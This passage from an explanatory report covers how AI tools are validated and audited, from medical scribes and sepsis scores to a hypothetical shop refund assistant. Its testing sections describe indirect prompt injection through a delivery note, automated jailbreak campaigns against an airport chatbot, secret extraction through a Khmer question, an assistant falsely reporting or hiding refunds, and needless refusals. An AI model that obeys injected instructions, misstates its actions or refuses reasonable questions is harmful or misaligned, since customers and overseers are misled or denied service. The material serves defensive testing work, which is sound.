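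Exclusions can also raise a model's measured sensitivity. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count had come back, and left out patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity there was about 42%, not 60%. A model can't predict sepsis that a patient already has on arrival, but a hospital that treats the tool as a safety net should know how many patients it doesn't cover.

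An auditor should compare patient groups on sensitivity at the threshold the hospital uses as well as on AUROC, because groups with the same AUROC can still have different shares of missed cases at that threshold. Wong and colleagues compared AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no sign that the model did notably worse for any group than that group's underlying sepsis rate would predict. In Oregon, only 53 Black patients had sepsis. If the model caught 32 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 47% to 72%, too wide to show whether the model missed a larger share of cases among them than among other patients.

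The reference standard can itself be unfair. At MetroHealth, Black patients made up 43% of visits but 30% of recorded sepsis cases. They may have had less sepsis, perhaps because they were younger, or doctors may have been slower to test and treat them. The records can't separate these explanations, because a patient counts as a case only if doctors tested and treated them. Chart review could help distinguish them.

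### Invented and missing statements in clinical notes

Many American doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. A scribe has no single score to check, so the auditor has to decide what to count as an error and whether to count errors by sentence or by note.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates by sentence for 450 notes. The team, which included staff of the scribe company Tortus, generated the notes from transcripts of staged consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no basis in the transcript. The notes left out 1,712 clinically important sentences of the 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%).

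These percentages look small partly because a note has about 29 sentences and a transcript about 110, many of which no doctor would write down. The doctors classed 84 of the inventions and 286 of the omissions as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about 19 major inventions and 64 major omissions per 100 notes.

Asgari and colleagues reduced errors by rewriting the model's prompt. From one version of the prompt to another, with 25 notes for each, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. The drop in hallucinations could easily be due to chance. They also refined the prompt on a small set of transcripts, so an auditor should repeat the test on consultations that the developers haven't seen.

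*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of AI-drafted notes from real visits that contained errors. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors volunteered to use an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 19 drafts, or 5.3% (95% interval 3.4% to 8.2%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it.

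The doctors rated their own visits, usually a few hours later, and the study did not check their ratings against recordings. They may have forgotten details that the scribe also left out. Each doctor used their own judgment to rate severity, and because they had volunteered, they were probably more enthusiastic about the technology than their colleagues. But they knew their patients, unlike the reviewers of staged transcripts.

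Doctors are supposed to correct the drafts, but 14.9% of the 960 drafts for which the vendor supplied editing data entered the record unchanged. If doctors edited drafts with serious errors no more often than other drafts, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record unchanged with a serious error. Doctors probably do edit those drafts more often, but they may also edit a draft and leave its serious error in place.

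Vendors' error rates are hard to compare when they use different units. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies in which rates of invented content ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the 30 studies tested the software on data from outside the institutions that developed it. A hospital given an error rate by a vendor should find out whether it is calculated per sentence or per note, and whether it includes minor errors.

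An AI scribe's note can match the English conversation and still be wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated visits with an interpreter who made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other 12. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting what the patient said, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. In one, the interpreter left out the patient's remark that he did not hear well. The researchers could detect the omission because they had scripted the original words. An auditor who compared the note only with the English speech would have missed these errors, which put only patients who need an interpreter at risk.

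### When people use the tool

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested how well chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search and their own knowledge.

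When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with those users. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

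In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because people had left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. People then failed to pick the right suggestion from those they received. The models also made their own mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

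Bean and colleagues found the gap by testing the same models and scenarios with and without people. They also tried two cheaper substitutes, neither of which would have shown it. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were higher than people's results at naming a condition in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their results at choosing what to do in 26. When a language model played the patient, the results were better than with real people and only weakly related to theirs.

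The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. Participants were also acting out a scenario, not describing their own pain. But a company that offers a new chatbot to patients still can't infer from an exam score how well people will do with it.

### Does care improve?

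An accurate tool may not change patient outcomes, so only the fourth stage can establish a benefit. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) shows that manufacturers rarely reach this stage with devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

For a quick answer, researchers sometimes compare a hospital's outcomes before and after it introduces a tool. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's sepsis score improved outcomes, and it had this design. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. But alerts may also lead staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis died before, and alerts then added 50 mild cases in which nobody died, the death rate would fall from 20% to 13% even though the alerts saved no lives.

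*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The tool, a language model inside the patient-record system, commented on the clinician's notes during the visit. The researchers randomised the 103 clinicians instead of the patients, because a clinician who learns from the tool's advice in one consultation still knows it in the next. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

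Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. But the two groups of clinicians worked in different mixes of clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one added.

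In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. If the trial had measured only the notes, the tool would have looked like a clear success. Better notes may still lead to better health in the long run, and the trial had too little data to detect a small benefit because failures were rarer than the researchers had expected.

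As with the chatbots, much depended on what people did with the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 of these cases, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716. Testing only the model's accuracy would not have shown how clinicians responded to its warnings.

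The trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but provides little evidence about rare ones. Simulations mentioned in the paper suggest that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events.

### Clearance, recalls and planned updates

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. That older product may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. The route doesn't generally require a prospective study in patients, so a device can be sold legally with evidence from only the first stage.

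*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether devices with thinner evidence are more likely to be recalled. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled, often several times, and 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

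*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar raw difference among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap became much less certain after the researchers adjusted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, the estimated one-year recall risk was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlapped almost entirely. The analysis may understate the link because it also adjusted for reported problems, and weak testing could lead to recalls through those problems. Neither study can prove that better testing prevents recalls, because other differences between devices can distort the comparison. For example, devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate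 of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone.

A low recall rate also doesn't mean that a device is accurate. A device is recalled only after somebody notices a fault, and a missed warning leaves little trace. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and official safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may have used a different product name, but a regulator relying on these sources would have had no advance warning of about half the recalls.

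Surveillance also has to keep up with changes to the product. A significant change normally requires a new FDA review, which works poorly for software that improves every few months. Since 2022, US law has therefore let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* for review along with the device. The FDA expects the plan to describe the intended changes, how each will be tested, and the risks. If a later version stays within the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another review. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a provider has fixed in advance and documented in its first conformity assessment.

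A plan for a sepsis score might allow yearly retraining on recent patients if, on records not used to develop either version, the new version catches at least as many cases as the old one, raises no more false alarms, and performs no worse for any large group of patients. The plan could not cover a use that the original evidence didn't address, such as predicting sepsis in children.

Such plans work less well if another company supplies the underlying model, because the manufacturer may learn of an update only when its product starts behaving differently. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper sets no requirements, but monitoring may have to cover the supplier's model as well as the finished device, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled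 Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA is also considering whether to assess these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two steps. Benchmarks would first test clinical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour. "Clinical confirmation" would follow, ranging from a test on past patient data through silent running to a randomised trial. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that the second step should include real people when a product talks directly to patients, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real users would do.

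### Do these demands delay useful tools?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents many of the companies that the rules would cover, but delay can harm patients. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in deaths. If a warning tool works, every month of testing leaves some patients without a warning that could have helped them. The case against delay is stronger in places like the Kenyan clinics, where clinicians often have no senior colleague to consult and the language model cost about four US cents per patient.

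Most of the useful evidence doesn't take long to collect. Dutta and colleagues' silent run lasted less than six months and exposed no patient to a false alarm. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in under three months. The doctors in California took a median of 38 seconds to enter each rating. By contrast, Epic's first sepsis score had been on the market for about three years before the Michigan results appeared, and more than 100 health care organisations still used it in August 2025, although Epic had released a better version in 2022.

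Not every delay leads to deaths, since some of the delayed tools don't help. A poor alert takes nurses away from other patients, and they may learn to ignore the next one. Critics are right that a large randomised trial for every device would be wasteful. Software that measures the heart's pumping from a scan can reasonably rely on a good external validation, but software that tells patients whether to go to hospital needs a study with the people who will use it.

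Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The existing surveillance databases are weak, which is a good reason to be cautious about that exchange. Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which clearance would expire unless the manufacturer produced confirming data. Hospitals could then buy a sepsis score without waiting for a trial, and the manufacturer would have a deadline for showing that it works on their patients.

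## Testing applications built on general-purpose models

Insurers, airports and shops, like medical device makers, often build products on a language model they don't control. Few train their own, so they pay a developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI for access to one. The developer has usually tested the model, but it can't have tested every product that other companies make with it.

Suppose an online shop builds a refund assistant on a general-purpose model. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The assistant finds the order, checks the returns policy, and either pays a refund of up to £100 or passes the case to an employee.

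### What the product adds

The shop has put five things around the model, and each can fail while the model works normally.

| Part | In the refund assistant | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A standing prompt that explains when to pay | The prompt doesn't mention sale items |
| Documents | The returns policy, which the assistant searches | The search finds last year's policy |
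| Tools | Programs that look up orders and pay refunds | The payment program pays twice after a lost connection |
| Permissions | Access to orders, and a £100 limit | The assistant can open any customer's orders |
| Safeguards | Filters on incoming and outgoing messages | A filter blocks a complaint about a broken kitchen knife |

The other parts of a product can also make it safer than the model alone. If the payment program rejects any payment above £100, a customer who gets the model to promise £5,000 still receives no money.

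### What deployers in Singapore tested

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot shows how companies test such products. The AI Verify Foundation ran the pilot in 2025 on 17 applications, including the colonoscopy tool. Most of them summarised text, answered questions from documents or extracted facts from files. Only three used a model to direct a series of actions, so the pilot offers little evidence about products like the refund assistant.

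Inaccuracy was the most common concern, with 15 applications, followed by breaches of sector rules and unsafe content, with nine each, and unfair bias and damage to reputation, with five each. Some deployers, including Standard Chartered, began by rating a long list of AI risks. Others, including Changi Airport, began with what could harm their users or their reputation. The foundation found that the second approach was often faster, though a deployer may have to do more work afterwards to justify its choices.

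Testers used four kinds of test material, often in combination. They tested ten applications with simulated situations, such as unusual requests from ordinary users, nine with a fixed set of cases written for each application, and seven with deliberate attacks. They apparently tested only five with ready-made benchmarks, although the foundation's chart mislabels the bar for benchmarks.

Benchmarks were rare because their questions have the same correct answers everywhere, while most deployers wanted to know whether their product answered correctly from their own documents. No public benchmark covers Changi Airport's transit arrangements or a shop's returns policy. The testing firm AIDX did run general content safety benchmarks on a government health chatbot, but it concluded that fixed or universal test sets could not capture how such an application behaves in real use (AI Verify Foundation,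 *AIDX x Synapxe*, 2025).

### Guidance since the pilot

The foundation's parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), drew on the pilot to write voluntary guidelines. The 2025 consultation draft covered four risks, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*: hallucination (invented or wrong statements), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. IMDA published version 1.0, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, in January 2026 and added a fifth risk, bias in decision making.

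IMDA's kit has three steps: choose the relevant risks and set thresholds, test, and judge the results. Testers start with the product's final output and then look at its parts. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, because a medical tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some risks, but none for bias or data leakage, because these depend too much on the decisions a product makes and the data it can reach.

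*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) assigns tests to six risks of LLM features in fields such as health care and finance. Its examples come from an assistant that answers staff questions about clinical research software.

| Risk | Main test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing facts | Questions with answers from experts | Mixing old and current procedures |
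| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests the assistant should refuse | Clinical comments from a tool meant only for product guidance |
| Privacy and security | Made-up personal details planted in the data | Repeating those details |
| Bias | Paired requests that differ only in the group | Fuller guidance for large academic centres than for small sites |
| Instability after changes | A frozen set of tests, run again after each change | Weaker refusals after a change of model |
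| Attack and misuse | Deliberate attacks, with the successful ones added to the frozen set | Obeying commands hidden in logs |

Zhou also assigns each test to one of three layers: the filters, the software that writes prompts and finds documents, or the wider application that users see. This helps a team decide who should fix a failure. Treating instability as a separate risk makes sense when another company supplies and updates the model.

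The framework has no measures or thresholds, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations. The abstract mentions a case study, but the paper contains only examples of failures, with no counts. The checklist is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that teams who follow it find more faults.

### Building the cases

Each test case for the refund assistant needs a customer, an order, a message and a correct result. The shop can take many cases from past emails, but few of those will come from customers who lie skilfully. Thirteen of the 17 teams in Singapore had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

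The software company Tookitaki makes FinMate, an assistant that writes up warnings about possible money laundering and answers investigators' questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro, which had no real client data, invented warnings whose facts it knew. Resaro tested 200 write-ups in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 from records with errors such as negative ages and misspelt names. It checked the amounts, dates and names for *precision*, the share of stated facts that are right, and *recall*, the share of required facts that appear. If a write-up should contain ten facts and states eight, of which six are right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.

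A team can also write test questions from the product's own documents. An insurer's public chatbot gives road safety advice based on a guide of about 200 pages. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), the testing firm Verify AI split the guide into chunks and had a language model write questions about each chunk. The firm ran 10,000 ordinary queries, 100,000 on driving topics that the guide might not cover, and 50,000 attacks.

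At 50 questions per page, the ordinary queries can test nearly every page. But questions about the same page overlap, like the bank's variations on the same recorded calls, so they provide far fewer than 10,000 independent cases.

One clear finding from the insurer's test was that many of the answers counted as errors were refusals to answer reasonable questions about road safety. A single accuracy score would have combined these refusals with wrong answers. The two need different fixes, because a wrong answer may come from a bad search and a needless refusal from an overcautious filter. Changi Airport's testers also measured how often its chatbot, AskMax, refused questions that its documents could answer.

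IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These are enough to expose common faults, but 50 answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and 200 rule out only those above about 1.5%. IMDA also repeats the pilot report's mistaken claim that about 10,000 prompts can detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That would take about 92,000 prompts. With 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

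### Testing the stages in between

Suppose the shop asks its assistant 100 questions about the returns policy and gets 81 right answers. To improve that figure, the shop needs to know why the other 19 were wrong. The logs show that the search found the right passage for 80 questions, and the assistant answered 76 of those correctly. The search failed for the other 20, but the assistant guessed five of those answers correctly.

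The total would rise to 95 if the search always found the right passage, even if the model read no better, but only to 85 if the model never misread a passage. The five lucky guesses also hide a fault, because the assistant probably relied on what most shops do and would be wrong if this shop changed its policy.

SoftServe checked the colonoscopy tool's extracted facts separately from its advice for the same reason. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) also describes a check for contradictions, such as a report that lists no adenomas (a type of polyp) but gives a size for the largest one. A short program can find these without a correct answer to compare against, so the hospital could run it for every new patient. SoftServe also noticed that extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than asking for all eight at once.

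Another method is to remove one part and run the test again. If the shop switches off its input filter and the number of successful attacks stays the same, the filter isn't protecting against those attacks, and it may still be blocking honest customers.

These tests require access to more than an application's final answers, which were all Verify AI could see of the insurer's chatbot. It found frequent hallucinations but struggled to confirm them or explain their cause because it could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved. The insurer presumably had that information and could have shared it. A company that buys a product from a vendor should ask for retrieval logs in the contract, so that they are available if it later needs an audit.

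### Attacking the product

An attacker can write to the refund assistant directly, perhaps claiming to be a manager. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in something the assistant will read, such as a line in a delivery note to approve the full amount. Testers should try both, since a filter on customers' messages may not check the delivery note.

Automated tools can try many variations of a hostile prompt. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how the firm PRISM Eval sent AskMax about 27,000 such prompts, using software that kept refining them based on the replies. The prompts covered six areas, including hate speech and illegal activity. Another language model scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful help), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

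PRISM Eval reports the average number of steps an attack needs, but the industry has not agreed on how many steps an attack should need before a public chatbot counts as robust enough. The firm also compared AskMax with language models that had no product around them, and acknowledged that the comparison was limited. Its tool was designed mainly for such models, and the firm concluded that future tests of complete chatbots would need more attacks suited to their context.

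Testers can design better attacks when they know how a product works. AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes the testing of a WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages by searching the web and scanning links. Its operators worried that criminals would get it to label a scam as genuine. The testing firm, Advai, learned how the service passes work from one step to the next and used this to improve its attacks.

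Some attackers are employees, and Resaro tested whether FinMate would help a bank's investigators break the rules, for example by revealing another customer's personal details or advising how to close warnings automatically. General tests of a language model are unlikely to include the request about closing warnings, which sounds harmless to anyone outside the trade.

Testers also need to attack in the languages that customers use. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) gives an example in which extracting a protected secret in English took more than an hour and 58 techniques, while one simple question in Khmer extracted it immediately. A single example can't show how large the gap usually is, but it is a good reason for a shop with Khmer-speaking customers not to rely on English tests.

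### Scoring by people and by models

Simple programs are best for marking answers that are a number, a date or a fixed choice, because they are cheap to run and always give the same result. For free text, testers in the pilot mostly used people, a language model, or both. The insurer's 160,000 queries took about 46 hours of staff time and less than £1,000 in model fees, because models wrote most of the questions and marked nearly all the answers. FinMate's 700 cases took about 150 hours, including the time to set up the test platform and prepare the data. Resaro also had to write software to match facts in loosely structured text.

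A model used as a judge can make the same mistakes as the model it marks, favour longer answers, or give different verdicts on the same answer. Its instructions may also be ambiguous. For example, "faithfulness" could mean that the documents support each statement, or only that they don't contradict it. An assistant that invents a free gift-wrapping service would fail the first test but pass the second if the documents never mention wrapping.

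Even a fairly good judge can distort the results when errors are rare. Suppose the shop collects 3,000 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The judge catches 90% of the wrong answers and flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge flags | 54 | 147 | 201 |
| Judge passes | 6 | 2,793 | 2,799 |
| Total | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

The judge reports an error rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. If the shop knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the figure:

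true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 2%. The shop has to estimate the sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.95) by having people mark a sample, and the corrected rate is only as reliable as that sample.

People should therefore read some answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. If they read all 201 flagged answers, they will find the 54 real errors among them. If they also read 300 randomly chosen passed answers and find no errors, up to about 1% of all the passed answers, or 28, could still be wrong, so the total would be between 54 and about 82. In a test of a Malaysian customer service chatbot, experts reviewed only the high-risk answers with low safety scores, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025). This saves expert time and can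 correct false alarms, but it can't find an offensive answer that the automatic scoring mistook for safe.

At Changi Airport, the firm Guardrails AI ran about 100 simulated conversations per topic and used three automated judges to check for hallucination, toxic speech and needless refusal. The hallucination judge split each reply into separate claims and looked for each one in the airport's documents. The team adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until their decisions matched the airport's criteria, then had people review a sample from every topic. That final sample should contain conversations the team didn't use for the adjustments, or the judges will look more accurate than they are.

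Pilot participants wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. The pilot could not show how much testers' results differ now, because the two firms that tested AskMax looked for mostly different risks.

### Checking what actually happened

A judge that reads only the conversation will pass an assistant that politely tells the customer it has refunded £40. Palia and colleagues distinguish five kinds of evidence that such a test can confuse. In the shop's case they are:

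- the assistant's statement that it has paid
- its request to the payment program
- the program's reply
- the change in the shop's accounts
- a judgment on whether the assistant had authority to pay

The first three can look right when no money has moved, for example if the payment program accepts a request and the bank later rejects it. To check the fourth, the tester has to look at the accounts, preferably again the next day. For the fifth, the tester has to compare the payment with the customer's identity, the order, the returns policy and the assistant's permissions. A refund can reach the customer's bank account and still be a failure if that customer did not buy the kettle.

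Some benchmarks already check results this way. Palia and colleagues cite τ-bench, which compares the final state of a database with the correct one, and SWE-bench, which runs software tests on code after a model has changed it. A shop needs its own version because its accounts and rules are specific to it. It has to build a test copy of its ordering and payment systems, with known balances and realistic limits on access. If the copy lets the assistant open any order but the real system doesn't, the test will report leaks that could not happen. A copy that is stricter than the real system is worse, because the test will miss real leaks.

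The tester should also check the accounts after conversations that end in a refusal. An assistant might issue a refund, then read the policy and tell the customer that the shop can't refund the order, and the conversation would show no sign of the payment.

Outcome checks take a lot of work to set up, and a product that only drafts text hardly needs them. For the colonoscopy summary, the equivalent check compares what the tool produced with what the hospital's system saved.

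### What carries over from the model maker's tests

The shop wants to avoid repeating tests that the model's developer has already run. IMDA treats the developer's results as one piece of information about how likely a risk is. It also warns that *fine-tuning*, or training a model further for a particular job, can weaken the model's safeguards. Changi General Hospital's tool runs on a fine-tuned version of Claude, so tests of the standard Claude are weaker evidence about the tool.

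In a November 2026 paper, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft separate three questions: whether the product inherits a weakness of the model, whether the product's safeguards stop that weakness from causing harm, and whether a result measured on the model still holds for the product. To claim that the result still holds, an evaluator needs what they call an argument for *evidence transfer*. This argument has to identify which parts are the same, which have changed, how those changes could affect the result, and what would require a new test.

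| Developer's result | What the shop can reuse | What the shop still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely writes hateful text | Good initial evidence, if nobody has fine-tuned the model | A sample of angry customers' messages, with the shop's prompt and filters in place |
| Attackers can sometimes hijack the model through documents | A warning that the assistant probably has the same weakness | Whether hidden instructions can cause a payment |
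| The model scores well on general knowledge | Very little | Answers about the shop's own policy |

Bad results from testing a model are usually easier to reuse for an application than good ones. If attackers can hijack the model, the shop should assume that they can also hijack its assistant until a limit elsewhere in the system makes a hijack harmless. Failed attacks on the model alone are weaker evidence, because the assistant gives attackers new ways in, such as the shop's delivery notes. The developer's evidence can still be useful because a shop could not afford to produce it. For example, NIST describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models.

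Some evidence suggests that a model's test results may not transfer from one setting to another. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same model could pass or fail hallucination tests in different systems, depending on the prompt and context. The firm gives no figures, and it sells tests of complete products. SoftServe's observation about extracting facts one at a time also supports this, because it concerns how a product uses its model. Bean and colleagues' study of medical chatbots provides stronger evidence, because the same models did far worse when members of the public typed the questions.

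None of this shows how often results fail to transfer, or which changes matter most. Palia and colleagues' position paper is based on their experience and earlier research. They chose their 12 example products, from coding agents to shopping assistants, for variety, and the harms they list for each are possibilities rather than recorded incidents. For a product that adds only a short prompt to a model, the developer's results might transfer very well. Researchers could measure how well results transfer by running the same tests on a bare model and on several products that use it, then adding one component at a time. Palia and colleagues leave this work to future studies.

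#### One claim, one decision

In the meantime, companies can try the record that Palia and colleagues propose for linking one claim to one decision. It has 13 parts, including the system's boundary, the way testers verified outcomes and the argument for any evidence that comes from elsewhere. Reviewers decide whether the evidence supports the claim, partly supports it, doesn't support it, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. The record ends with a short summary. For the shop it might read:

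Testers made 600 attempts to get version 4 of the refund assistant to pay more than £100 and checked each one against the accounts. The results support the claim that it cannot do so without an employee, but they do not show how often it refuses customers who deserve a refund. The shop may use it for orders up to £100 if employees review a sample of refusals. The shop must test again if the model, the policy or the payment program changes.

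This summary omits the developer's tests because the payment program enforces the limit whatever the model does. A claim that the assistant never insults customers would depend much more on those tests, and the record would have to include the reason they still apply.

Completing a thirteen-part record for every important claim is a lot of paperwork for a small company, and Palia and colleagues accept that the amount of detail should depend on how serious and reversible the harm is. They also warn that the record could become a box-ticking exercise if companies reward people for completing it. Nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving two groups of reviewers the same test results, asking one group to complete the record, and comparing how many unsupported claims each group approves.

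## Carrying out, reporting and repeating the audit

The record Palia and colleagues propose covers one claim about the shop's refund assistant, but an auditor has to weigh many claims together, often without having run the original tests. Suppose the shop wants to raise the assistant's refund limit from £100 to £500, and its payment processor insists on an audit first.

### From agreement to follow-up

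The shop and the auditor first agree on the criteria in writing. For example, the assistant must never pay above its limit without involving an employee, and it must refuse at most 5% of customers who deserve a refund. Setting the criteria before anyone sees the results stops the shop from choosing a requirement it already meets. They also agree on the version, the auditor's access, the fee and who will see the report.

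The auditor then collects documents, such as the standing prompt, the returns policy, earlier test results and customers' complaints. Interviews with the people who edit the prompt and the employees who take over difficult cases may show that the documents are out of date.

The auditor doesn't need to repeat all 600 of the shop's attempts to extract an excessive refund. If the shop recorded 30 of them wrongly, a random sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one, which the auditor would find by comparing the sample with the accounts. The auditor should also try new attacks, since rechecking the shop's tests can't reveal problems those tests missed.

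Each finding should state the criterion, the evidence and how serious the problem is. The shop may correct factual errors in the draft but shouldn't negotiate the judgment. The auditor later tests whatever the shop has fixed. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that the original failure should stay in the report even if the company fixes it during the audit, because a company that relies on auditors to find its dangers has already failed to build a safe system. They would also be suspicious of a company whose own staff had never reported a safety failure.

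### What the auditor can see

| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: answers to the auditor's own questions | How this version behaves on those questions | Why it fails, and how often real users meet the failure |
| Data and logs: records of use, retrieved passages, training data | How often recorded failures happen, and often which stage caused them | Behaviour in situations that haven't arisen |
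| Internals: code, model weights, training procedure | Whether the design matches the company's description, and where to look for weaknesses | How the whole product behaves, unless the auditor also runs it |

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor needs at least access to the finished system. With this access, auditors can test the actual product, the company reveals few secrets, and the same test works on products that are built very differently. Access to the training data or procedure alone provides weaker evidence, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently.

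Auditors who can see a system's internals can still catch a bad decision early. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave "reactions", such as the angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have demanded a justification for that weighting before it caused trouble.

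Cen and Alur argue that an AI system will respond to an auditor as it does in practice, unlike a hiring manager, who may behave better when audited. That is true only if the auditor tests the version, prompt and settings that customers use. The payment company's auditor should therefore submit some questions through the shop's public website without warning.

Who has to prove what is a separate question from access, and the answer can decide whether a tool passes the audit. Cen and Alur compare a statistical test's starting assumption with a legal presumption, which stands until somebody produces enough evidence against it. The hiring tool selected 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women. If the law presumes that the tool is fair, the auditor can't overturn the presumption, because the gap could be due to chance. If the law presumes that the impact ratio is below 0.8, the employer can't overturn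 that either, because the 95% interval for the ratio starts at 0.45.

#### Can the records be trusted?

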